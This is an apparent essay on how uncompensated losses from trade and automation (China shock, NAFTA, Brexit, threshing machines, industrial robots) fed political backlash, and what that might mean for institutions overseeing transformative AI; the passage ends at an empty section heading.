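# Uncompensated job losses, political backlash and the governance of transformative AI

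## The promise that losers will be compensated

Freer trade and labour-saving machinery have made rich countries richer, but some workers and towns have lost their livelihoods as a result. Economists and governments usually answer that the gains exceed the losses, so the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off, but often the winners did not compensate them. Researchers have traced part of the recent vote for populist parties to such losses. This history now matters for artificial intelligence because AI may take work from large numbers of people while governments are still building the institutions meant to control it. Angry voters could wreck those institutions or strengthen them.

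*Displacement* here means losing a job, or the chance to be hired, because a machine or a foreign producer now does the work. *Compensation* means money, services or guarantees, such as a monthly cheque or a training course, that people receive because they lost income, work or security through a change that benefits others.

### How a country can gain while some of its people lose

A country that opens to trade can buy some goods abroad for less than it costs to make them at home. It can then move its workers and machines towards what it makes well, and end up with more in total. But the gain comes from a change in prices, which also changes people's incomes. When imports make shirts cheaper, shoppers gain while people who earned their living sewing shirts lose.

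One might hope that the cheaper shirts would make it up to them. For at least one group they cannot, and Rodrik (2017), in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, gives a short proof. Suppose the country still makes some shirts after opening up, and that competition keeps the price of a shirt equal to its cost. Now measure every price and wage in shirts. A shirt then costs exactly 1, before and after. That cost consists entirely of payments to the people and equipment that make it, so if one group's pay rises, another's must fall. Write θ for each input's share of the cost and ŵ for the percentage change in its pay, and the condition is

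θ₁ŵ₁ + θ₂ŵ₂ + … = 0.

If less-schooled workers account for 60% of the cost of a shirt and skilled workers for 40%, a 6% rise in skilled pay means less-schooled pay has to fall by 4% to keep the cost the same. Less-schooled workers are then poorer whatever they buy. Their pay buys fewer shirts, and it loses even more of its value when spent on the goods the country exports, because those have become more expensive relative to shirts.

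This idealised model shows that somebody loses, but not how much. It does refute some common reassurances. Rodrik (2021), in *A Primer on Trade and Inequality*, points out that one cannot consistently argue for large gains from trade and also hold that the losses are only temporary adjustment costs. The losers may share a level of schooling, an occupation or a region.

Removing tariffs also shifts more income between groups per dollar of net gain when tariffs are already low, because the gain from removing a tariff grows with the square of the tariff, while the income shifted grows roughly in proportion to it. In Rodrik's calculations, about 5 dollars move between groups per dollar of net gain when tariffs start at 40%, and more than 20 dollars when they start at 10% or lower. Rodrik guesses that by the late 1990s, if not sooner, further trade deals in rich countries were mainly about how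 income is divided.

The sum above is zero because opening to trade changes prices but not methods of production. New technology, including AI, can let the same inputs produce more, so the sum can be positive and everyone's pay can rise at once. That outcome isn't guaranteed, since a loom that needs one weaver instead of ten may raise the output of cloth and the owner's profits while weavers' wages collapse. The model's assumptions imply that someone must lose from trade, but finding out whether anyone loses from a new technology takes evidence. The record is not very comforting. Rodrik reports a broad consensus among economists that technology and institutional changes, such as the decline of trade unions, did more than trade to produce the wage gaps and regional decline of recent decades.

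### Could pay, and does pay

Nineteenth-century economists were willing to judge a change that helped some people and hurt others by adding up happiness across individuals. By the 1930s many had given up on this method. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared it to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles.

A change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off is an improvement from any point of view, so judging it requires no such adding up. Economists call this a *Pareto improvement*, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, but hardly any real policy qualifies.

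In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore proposed a weaker test. A change passes the *Kaldor–Hicks test* if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high, benefiting landowners at the expense of people who ate bread. Kaldor wrote that whether the landowners should actually be compensated was "a political question". *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, states explicitly that the payment in the test is a theoretical possibility.

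A hypothetical reform brings its winners 100 and costs its losers 40, so the country as a whole is 60 richer. If the winners pay the losers 50, the winners are still 50 ahead and the losers are 10 ahead, so nobody has lost and the reform is a Pareto improvement. If the winners pay nothing, the losers are down 40 and the reform fails the Pareto test. It still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners *could* have compensated the losers.

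The net gain is 60 in both cases. Estimates of the gains from a trade agreement and forecasts of what AI will add to national income give this kind of figure, which doesn't show whether anybody received the 50. Any transfer above 40 and below 100 would leave both sides ahead, so even people who agree that the losers should be paid can still disagree widely about how much.

The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change produces more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test, which would make each situation better than the other. Adding up gains and losses in money avoids this contradiction if relative prices don't change, which is a reasonable assumption for a new bridge but a poor one for a technology that alters the price of most kinds of work.

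### The postwar bargain

For a few decades, rich countries had something like a standing arrangement to look after the losers. The political scientist John Ruggie named it *embedded liberalism*. Countries opened their markets to each other, and in return governments protected their own people from the shocks.

Ruggie (1982), in *International regimes, transactions, and change*, contrasts the postwar order with the two systems that came before it, both of which its negotiators wanted to avoid. Under the gold standard, before 1914, monetary policy aimed above all to hold the currency's value in gold, and prices and incomes at home had to adjust. After the First World War, with more people voting and workers' parties in parliament, governments could no longer run an economy that way, and attempts to restore the old system failed. In the 1930s countries tried to protect themselves with controls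 and quotas, and harmed one another.

Their compromise is visible in the detailed rules. The International Monetary Fund, founded to support stable exchange rates, could not block a country from changing its rate on the ground that its social policies had caused the imbalance. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that set the rules for commerce, generally prohibited import quotas but allowed them when a country ran short of foreign exchange, even if its own full-employment policies had caused the shortage. It also permitted emergency action when imports threatened to injure a domestic producer. According to Ruggie's *The Principles of Embedded Liberalism*, the lesson was that "markets that societies do not recognize as legitimate cannot last."

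The treaties left governments room to act, and western European governments used it to build unemployment insurance, training and other benefits for people who had lost work for any reason. Nobody calculated how much each person had lost from trade and paid them that amount. Rodrik thinks compensation works best as part of a country's general social policy, without a special programme for people harmed by trade. European employers agreed to bear the cost in exchange for an open economy.

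If the bargain was real, countries that trade more should have bigger governments. *The Expansion of the Public Economy* (Cameron, 1978) compared 18 rich countries and found that they did. Cameron had first suspected that left-wing parties explained the growth of government, but later recalled that some countries didn't fit (Cameron, 2006). The Netherlands had seen the largest rise in public revenue relative to national income since 1960, though the left had seldom governed there, and revenue had also risen unusually fast in Belgium and Ireland. All three are small countries that trade a great deal.

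Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, extended the finding to poor countries and suggested that public spending serves as insurance against the risks of trade. The link between openness and government size was strongest in countries whose export and import prices moved most unpredictably against each other. In the working-paper version, openness by itself no longer predicted government size once the analysis accounted for how risky a country's trade was.

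Later attempts to reproduce this finding have had mixed results. Farhad and Jetter (2019), in *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size*, examined 143 countries after 2000 and found the link only in democracies whose export prices swung widely. That fits the idea that voters demand protection and get it where their votes count, but it is only indirect evidence of compensation. The study's main measure is government spending on goods, services and staff, which excludes cash benefits, and a larger public sector could do very little for a textile town that has lost its mills.

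Rodrik (1997), in *Trade, social insurance, and the limits to globalization*, warned that economic integration could undermine this arrangement, because it raises the demand for social insurance but lets whatever governments would tax to fund it move abroad. Support for open markets might then erode until a return to protection became a serious possibility. The United States never fully adopted the arrangement. Its imports rose from 7% of national income in 1975 to 17% on the eve of the 2008 financial crisis, yet Rodrik finds that the government did little for the losers beyond minor changes to an existing aid programme. This was partly because a promise made to win agreement to a trade deal is easy to neglect once the deal is signed.

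### Backlash, populism and AI oversight

A *backlash* is an organised political demand to punish or reverse a change, or to replace those who allowed it. Discontent expressed only in opinion polls does not count. For example, when cheap grain pushed down farm prices in the 1870s and 1880s, every European country except Britain raised its agricultural tariffs.

*Populism* is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. The name goes back to American farmers, workers and miners of the late nineteenth century who blamed the gold standard and north-eastern bankers for falling prices and expensive credit. Populism can be left-wing, like Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela, or right-wing, like Donald Trump's in the United States. It overlaps with political backlash, but the two are not the same. Germany's tariffs of the 1870s, for example, came out of an alliance of landowners and industrialists,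 who were themselves part of the elite.

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI oversight* covers the laws, agencies, courts, audits and international agreements that a society uses to check and limit advanced AI. For example, government scientists test a new model before release to see whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Auditors check whether a company follows its published safety rules. Inspectors from several countries might one day verify that nobody is training a system that a treaty forbids. This work requires skilled staff, steady budgets, and officials whom a minister or a company cannot easily silence.

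### From lost jobs to AI oversight

The worry about AI and backlash is a chain of claims. People lose work or income because of AI. Governments fail to compensate them. The losers come to feel wronged and vote for candidates who promise to punish those responsible. Once in office, those candidates change the country's institutions in ways that weaken or strengthen AI oversight.

Each link can fail independently of the others. A firm may adopt AI and keep its staff. Unemployment insurance may support the workers who do lose their jobs. Those who get nothing may still not feel cheated, because people object more to unfairness than to loss itself. Rodrik asks readers to imagine two firms that go under, one because its rival worked harder and had better ideas, and the other because its rival bought from a supplier running twelve-hour shifts in dangerous conditions. The workers lose their jobs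 in both cases, but most audiences object only to the second. Compensation also does not reliably prevent populism. Europe has generous welfare states and many populists, though they have mostly campaigned against the EU and immigration rather than trade.

The step from hardship to votes is the most complicated. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik, 2020) distinguishes four routes. People who have lost out may want different economic policies. Insecurity may sharpen their sense of who belongs and who is an outsider, so that a vote with economic causes looks like a vote about culture. Parties may move towards populist programmes even if voters' preferences don't change. Finally, a party that is losing the economic argument may stir up questions of identity to change the subject. Rodrik found almost no systematic research on this last route.

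Votes for populists do not determine what happens to institutions. The American populist orator William Jennings Bryan never won the presidency. A populist who does win may have no interest in AI regulators, may distrust their experts and cut their budgets, or may distrust the AI companies more and give the regulators new powers.

A chain like this is easy to overrate because each step sounds plausible. If each of its five links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. That is still a high probability for something as important as the control of advanced AI, and oversight could also fail for reasons unrelated to jobs. Good evidence for one link is also not necessarily good evidence for the next. Economists have studied the surge of Chinese imports after 2000 in great detail, but a study showing that it changed votes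 in a furniture-making county is very little evidence of what the winning candidates later did to a regulator.

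## How import competition changed voting

China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Economists call this surge, together with the job losses it caused in competing regions, the *China shock*. It is probably the best-studied case of economic loss affecting votes, because it came fast, hit some towns hard while sparing others, and had its main causes inside China. Market reforms there had made factories far more productive. Policy outside China also contributed, as the US Congress gave China permanent access to low tariffs in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

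### The towns recovered and most of the workers did not

Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). That is about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs over those years. The loss was modest relative to the whole American labour market but large in towns that depended on textiles, furniture or home electronics. For each standard deviation (a common measure of how widely regions differ) of extra exposure to this competition, a region had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing workers by 2019.

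Few of the original manufacturing workers found jobs outside manufacturing or moved to other towns, although economists had expected them to. These workers became less likely to leave town than similar workers in less exposed places. Some stopped working, but most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings fell behind. Only those who had started in the top third of earners had more or less caught up by 2019.

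By 2013 the towns had gained as many jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants as they had lost in factories, and from then on their employment grew faster than in less exposed places. But most of the new jobs paid little, and they went largely to young people, women, US-born Hispanics and immigrants. The population also grew faster than employment, so the share of residents in work stayed low. Job totals in 2019 therefore reflected a recovery in which former factory workers, such as furniture makers, had little part.

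Layoffs also explain only part of the fall in manufacturing employment. Autor and colleagues attribute 56% of the long-run fall to young people who never entered the industry, and who would not appear in a count of dismissed workers.

### How to measure a region's exposure

If a town loses its factory and then votes for a populist, Chinese competition may not be the cause. Bad management or new machinery may have closed the factory, and a town in long decline might have changed its politics anyway. Researchers try to isolate the effect of Chinese imports with a *shift-share design*, which predicts how much those imports should have hurt each region based on the jobs people there held before imports surged.

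They start with each industry's share of a region's jobs at that earlier date. Then they measure how much imports from China grew in that industry across the whole country, as a percentage of the national market for its products. They multiply the two numbers and add up the results for all industries:

exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs × growth of Chinese imports in that industry)

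Two imaginary towns each have a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing. In the first, furniture provides 20% of all jobs and packaged food 5%. In the second, furniture provides 5% and packaged food 20%. Chinese furniture imports then grow by an amount equal to 5% of the American furniture market, and Chinese packaged food imports by 1% of the American packaged food market. The first town's exposure is 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.05, and the second's is 0.05 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.45. If the towns' votes later diverge, a trend common to all factory towns is not a good explanation, because both towns have the same share of jobs in manufacturing.

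Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product. In a housing boom, people buy more sofas, so imports of Chinese furniture and jobs in American furniture factories may rise together, and a simple comparison would make the imports look harmless. Researchers therefore want to isolate the import growth that comes from China's increasing ability to supply goods.

To isolate the import growth caused by changes in China rather than in American demand, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, looked at what China sold to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Better and cheaper Chinese sofas sell in both America and Germany, but an American housing boom does not make Germans buy them. They recalculated each American region's exposure using the eight countries' imports from China and the region's job shares by industry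 from ten years earlier. They then used this figure, which economists call an *instrumental variable*, to predict the region's actual exposure, and kept only the predicted part.

The method has two weaknesses. If demand for sofas rose in all nine countries at once, the measure would include some of that increase. The method also only compares regions with each other, so if news reports of factory closures had turned the whole country against trade equally, it would miss that shift.

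### Television, donations and seats in Congress

Autor and colleagues applied this design to American politics between 2000 and 2016. They measured exposure by *commuting zone*, a group of counties that share one labour market. They illustrated their results by comparing an area more exposed than three quarters of the country ("high-exposure" below) with an area more exposed than only one quarter ("low-exposure").

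The first outcome was which cable news channels people watched. Fox News is a conservative channel whose main rivals, CNN and MSNBC, have audiences that lean Democratic. Between 2004 and 2012, Fox's share of the three channels' combined audience rose by 5.2 percentage points more in the high-exposure area. People there didn't watch more cable news overall, so Fox gained at its rivals' expense. By 2016, the gains were two to three times larger among non-Hispanic whites than among other viewers of the same age.

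Autor and colleagues classified campaign donors as left-wing, moderate or right-wing by the candidates they funded. Between 2002 and 2010, left-wing donations grew about 35% more in the high-exposure district and right-wing donations about 23% more, with no clear effect among moderates. By 2016 the gap was about 55% for left-wing donations and about 26% for right-wing donations, though the right-wing estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

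In elections to the House of Representatives, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the high-exposure district between 2002 and 2010. The Republican share of the vote did not rise with exposure, and the estimate is slightly negative. A party can lose votes overall and still gain seats if it gains votes in competitive districts. For example, if its share rises from 49% to 52% in one district and falls from 70% to 64% in another of the same size, it has fewer votes but one more seat. Something like this seems to have happened, since Republicans appear to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe Republican ones, although none of these separate estimates is precise.

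The gain in seats first appeared in 2010, when many candidates from the Tea Party, a movement on the right of the Republican Party, won election to Congress. The gain lasted through 2016. Conservative Republicans benefited most, mostly by replacing moderate Democrats. Between 2002 and 2016, their chance of winning rose by 13.2 percentage points more in the high-exposure district.

The result depended heavily on an area's racial and ethnic makeup. In areas with a non-Hispanic white majority, exposure helped conservative Republicans. In other areas, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points and lowered the chance of electing a moderate Democrat by almost exactly as much. Republicans gained overall because this shift among Democrats did not change the party balance, and white-majority areas make up about 370 of the 432 districts in the study. Autor and colleagues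 warn that splitting the data like this raises the risk of a chance finding.

Import competition had a small effect on vote shares in presidential elections. The Republican vote share rose by about 0.9 percentage points more in high-exposure counties between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1 point more between 2000 and 2016. Autor and colleagues nevertheless calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if the shock had been half as large. Their calculation assumes that the shock affected the result only through these local vote shares.

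Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right. An estimate conventionally counts as statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The estimates for Fox News and for Republican seats only just reach that level, and those for presidential votes and conservative Republicans fall a little short. None would be very convincing alone, but television ratings, donation records and election returns come from separate sources and all show moderates or the left losing ground in exposed areas. However, Autor and colleagues have no preferred explanation for why donations polarised while television audiences simply moved right.

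### The earlier swing to the Democrats

*Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (Che, Lu and colleagues, 2015, revised 2020) found that voters in counties exposed to Chinese competition first moved towards the Democrats. The paper starts from a tariff law that Congress passed in 2000. Until then, Chinese goods faced low US tariffs, averaging 4%, only because the president renewed a waiver every year. If Congress had blocked a renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates dating from 1930, which averaged 34%. The new law removed that threat, which had given companies a reason to hesitate before investing in supplies from China.

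The gap between the two rates measures how much the law changed for each industry. Che and colleagues averaged these gaps across each county's industries, weighting them by jobs. Most of the variation comes from the 1930 rates, which could not have been set in response to an industry's troubles in the 1990s.

They then compared a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. In House elections from 2002 to 2008, the Democratic share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points higher, relative to the 1990s, in the more exposed county. This advantage began to fade in 2010 and had disappeared by 2014.

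Votes in Congress on trade bills suggest that voters in exposed counties favoured the Democrats because the party offered more protection, and for as long as it did. Che and colleagues compared Democrats and Republicans who had narrowly won their seats and so represented similar electorates. The two groups voted alike on trade in the 1990s. In the early 2000s the Democrats were much more likely to vote for restrictions, and in the 2010s the groups voted alike again. The tariffs of 2018–2019 fit this pattern. Autor and colleagues report that the tariffs increased support for Donald Trump in the places they protected, even though the promised factory jobs did not appear.

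The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, mainly because they measure from different years. If an exposed county gave Democrats 50% of its vote in the 1990s, 52.4% in the early 2000s and 50% again in 2016, it would show a swing to the Republicans since 2002 but no net change since 1992. Autor and colleagues start their analysis of Congress in 2002 because states redraw their districts after each census, which makes it hard to compare a district before and after. But manufacturing employment fell by 19% between 2000 and 2007, and two thirds of that fall came between the elections of November 2000 and November 2002, so a study that begins in 2002 misses voters' first reaction.

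The studies also measure different outcomes. Che and colleagues measure votes. Autor and colleagues found a Republican gain in House seats but, like Che and colleagues, none in House votes.

The presidential results are harder to reconcile. Che and colleagues, with data up to 2016, find that exposure had no effect on the presidential vote, while Autor and colleagues find an effect of roughly one point. Autor and colleagues object that Che's team mixed elections in which a sitting president was running with elections in which none was, which is a reasonable criticism. They also object that Che's team studied an earlier period, but that applied to a version of the paper whose data stopped in 2008. Turnout also rose with exposure in one study but not in the other. The popular story that the China shock elected Trump rests on the presidential estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the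 finding about Congress.

### NAFTA and the Democratic South

An earlier trade deal, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), seems to have moved voters further and for longer. It took effect in January 1994 and removed almost all US tariffs on Mexican goods within a few years. In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022) identified the counties whose jobs in 1990 depended on tariff-protected industries in which Mexico was a strong exporter. These industries mostly made textiles, clothing, shoes and leather goods.

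By 2000 the most exposed quarter of counties had lost roughly 5% to 8% of their jobs relative to the least exposed quarter. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths from the mid-1980s until 1993, which makes it more likely that NAFTA caused the later gap. People did not move away in noticeable numbers, and government aid offset little of the job loss.

Before NAFTA, these counties, many of them in the upper South, were more likely to vote Democratic than any other group. By the early 2000s they were among the most Republican. Compared with the least exposed quarter of counties, they had moved about 5 percentage points towards the Republicans in presidential elections, enough to turn an even split into a ten-point lead.

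NAFTA moved many more votes than the deal with China, even though China eventually sold the United States much more. Choi and colleagues think this is because voters noticed NAFTA. Ross Perot, a businessman, won 19% of the vote as an independent candidate for president in 1992 after campaigning largely against the agreement. President Bill Clinton then pushed it through Congress against the wishes of the Democratic Party's base. Network news programmes gave far more time to trade and jobs in 1992 and 1993 than when Chinese imports surged a decade later. Many of the voters who left the Democrats over NAFTA already agreed with Republicans about abortion and guns. They had stayed with the Democrats for economic reasons, and NAFTA removed their main reason to stay.

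Counties with few college graduates might have left the Democrats over other issues too, and the county results are weaker once the analysis allows these counties a separate political trend. The Democratic loss holds up better under this adjustment than the Republican gain.

Choi and colleagues also used a survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994. Those who favoured limits on imports in 1992 were more likely to have moved towards the Republicans by 1994, even after accounting for their views on other issues. Because the survey followed individuals, a change in who lived in a county cannot explain the result. However, the result links the switch to opinions about trade rather than to job loss, and many people who oppose free trade have never lost a job because of it.

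### Brexit and western Europe

In June 2016 Britain voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, divided Great Britain into 167 regions and measured each region's exposure to growth in imports from China between 1990 and 2007. To isolate the growth caused by Chinese supply, they used China's exports to the United States, which should have little to do with conditions in British regions.

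A region one standard deviation more exposed to import competition than another gave Leave about 2 percentage points more of its vote. By this estimate, the Leave share in the heavily exposed Gwent Valleys in Wales should have been about 4.5 points higher than in the lightly exposed area around Cardiff. The actual gap was 16 points, so import competition accounts for a little over a quarter of it. An effect of this size could still have been important, because the referendum was decided by less than four points.

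Import competition affected how people voted even if they had not personally lost anything. People in service jobs, which do not compete with Chinese factories, responded to the shock about as much as everyone else, and only retired people seem not to have responded. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people were reacting to the state of their region. If so, a payment to each dismissed worker, however generous, would not reach many of the people whose votes were affected.

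Hostility to immigration strongly predicted a Leave vote, but the number of immigrants in a region did not. Hostility was greater where the import shock had been stronger, so voters may have expressed discontent over economic decline as opposition to immigration. In the version that Colantone and Stanig (2018) published two years later, immigration is associated with a higher Leave vote when they count only people from the countries that had recently joined the EU.

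*Not so far east*, an independent study of the same referendum, reproduced the effect of Chinese imports and found that imports from central and eastern Europe had an effect up to three times as large. The difference might reflect media coverage and the number of migrants from each region, which suggests that voters' response to import competition depends partly on where the imports come from.

Colantone and Stanig found the same pattern beyond Britain in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, which used the same kind of measure to study elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Regions more exposed to import competition voted more for nationalist and protectionist parties, mainly those of the radical right. Studies of France, Germany and Italy have found similar patterns.

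Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, call it a puzzle that people who lost from trade did not vote for parties that promised to share the gains. Exposure to import competition had no significant effect on support for left-wing parties that were sceptical of globalisation, and if anything it reduced support for left-wing parties that favoured trade. The parties that gained typically offered protection from foreigners but disliked redistribution at home.

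Across 23 rich democracies, the combined vote share of parties more protectionist than their country's long-run norm rose from about 30% in the early 1990s to about 60%, but surveys show no general rise in protectionist opinion. People can vote for a protectionist party because they are angry at the other parties, so a government may be mistaken if it treats the result as a demand for tariffs.

Colantone and Stanig attribute the Leave vote to job losses without adequate compensation. This is plausible given Britain's fairly thin safety net, but their main comparison between regions includes only imports and immigration, not what the losers received, so it cannot show whether better compensation would have changed their votes.

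## How earlier automation changed voting

Chinese imports explain only about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost between 2000 and 2007. Automation accounts for some of the rest. Because AI is also a labour-saving technology, voters' reaction to earlier automation may be a better guide to the politics of AI than their reaction to trade. There is less evidence on automation, since researchers began studying how robots affect elections only in the late 2010s. The evidence is also puzzling, because voters in places that lost jobs to automation shifted towards politicians who hardly mentioned it.

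### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing grain by hand, which meant beating it with a flail to loosen it from the husks. Threshing provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought more of them.

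In August 1830 the Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent and soon spread across 45 counties. Before the end of the year, farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires and attacked local authorities and 514 threshing machines. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians had long listed threshing machines among the causes of the riots, along with a poor harvest, the loss of common land and a failing system of poor relief. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the machines' contribution. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

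This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830 the two kinds of parish had been equally peaceful, and they were similar in population density and in how much grain they grew overall.

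Using the soil method, the estimate is more than six extra riots per recorded machine, while the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The larger number overstates the likely effect because most machines were not advertised in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If each recorded machine represents about nine actual machines, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine.

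The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones, perhaps because labourers near towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both findings suggestive because the soil method did not work in these smaller samples.

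According to the abstract of the 2017 working paper *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. The published article does not repeat this claim, so the claim is weak evidence that the rioters won anything.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Unlike most of the rioters of 1830, today's factory workers can vote. The modern studies concern *industrial robots*, which are reprogrammable and can do several tasks, such as welding or packing, without a human operator. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It uses the shift-share design of the trade studies, with new robots per worker in place of import growth, so a region that had long specialised in carmaking counts as heavily exposed.

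Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may also be more likely to support mainstream parties in good times, which could hide any effect of robots on voting. Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot growth from growth in the same industries in the other countries. They found that radical-right parties won about 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions that were one standard deviation more exposed to robots in the two years before an election. That increase is large relative to those parties' average vote share of 5.7%, though small relative to the whole electorate.

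Regional results do not show which people changed their vote. Looking up each voter's current job would not help much, because automation may already have changed it. A welder who loses a job at a car plant and becomes a cleaner would appear to be safe from robots. A school-leaver who would once have joined the plant never appears as a car worker at all. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated what job each person would probably have held in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived:

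vulnerability of a person = sum over occupations of (probability that someone of the same age, sex, education and region worked in that occupation × how easily machines can do the work)

For about 100,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, they multiplied this figure by the growth of robots in the respondent's country. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to expect unemployment within a year. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and more likely to vote for the radical right.

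The follow-up, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that this link remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and worries about status. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, compared with average support of about 5%.

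The individual result is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Within one country and one election, a person's exposure depends only on age, sex, education and region, and men with little schooling may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. When Anelli and colleagues accounted for occupational class and basic values in the 2019 paper, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained clearly positive. The comparison between regions doesn't depend on these personal traits, and its result is in the same direction.

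As with Chinese imports, the left did not benefit. Exposed voters moved from the pro-trade left and the free-market right to the protectionist right, while support for the protectionist left did not clearly change. Yet Anelli and colleagues cite two surveys in which workers at greater risk of automation wanted the government to do more about inequality. They suggest that promises of redistribution had lost credibility as public money ran short after the financial crisis. The main parties had also come to offer similar welfare policies, and automation had weakened the unions that used to connect factory workers with the left.

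### Losing standing without losing the job

Many people whose work is disappearing are never dismissed. Routine work, which follows set procedures in a factory or an office, still employs 25% to 30% of workers in rich democracies. It is shrinking mainly because people leave it faster and fewer enter, while many of those already in it stay until they retire. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used repeated surveys of the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study how routine workers' politics changed as their careers diverged.

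Kurer found that support for right-wing populists came from a sense of falling behind the rest of society rather than from unemployment or acute hardship. Routine jobs had long brought respect, a decent living and some hope of promotion. According to Kurer, people who stayed in a shrinking occupation worried about their position and became more receptive to nostalgic, socially conservative politics, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands.

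Swiss evidence partly contradicts this. *(When) Do Critical Life Events Push People to the Populist Radical Right?* (Voorpostel, Kuhn and Monsch, 2020) compared the same people before and after a crisis and found that unemployment, the end of a relationship and a health crisis each raised support for the Swiss People's Party. Changes in people's finances could not explain the effect. Voorpostel and colleagues looked at anyone who became unemployed, while Kurer looked only at routine workers, which may account for some of the disagreement. Neither study supports the idea that people vote for populists because they have become poor.

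If Kurer is right that the voters most drawn to populism still earn a wage, unemployment benefits and retraining would go to other people. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may be an ineffective remedy, but this is conjecture, because the study measured how careers affect votes, not how benefits do.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 American counties. For each county, they measured the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016, and how many robots per thousand workers local industries had added since 2011. A county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure moved towards Donald Trump by 1.3 percentage points more than a county at the 25th.

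Most of that gap reflects other differences between counties. For example, robot-heavy counties had fewer graduates and were more often rural. When Frey and colleagues compared counties within the same state and accounted for education, race, manufacturing and Chinese imports, among other things, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points. It rose to about 0.9 points when they predicted each area's exposure from its 1980 industries, which recent local troubles could not have affected. A second check, based on European robot adoption, was too imprecise to be useful once they included all the other factors.

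Frey and colleagues then used the estimate behind the 0.9-point gap to calculate who would have won with fewer robots. They found that if exposure to robots had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But her victory would have depended on Pennsylvania, where the calculated margin is 0.01 percentage points. If the same calculation uses the smaller estimate, Trump keeps Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and wins the election.

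The calculation for Chinese imports gave the same three states. Both calculations can be correct, because in such a close election, almost anything that moved a few votes can look decisive. Neither shows that robots or imports were the main reason people voted for Trump.

All these studies count robots, which, as Frey and colleagues point out, leaves out software. That omission matters because much of AI will do office work. The closest precedent is computerisation. A British study summarised by Anelli and colleagues found that educated workers in computer-heavy industries became more likely to vote Conservative, while those who lost out were more likely to support the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU.

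### Staying at home

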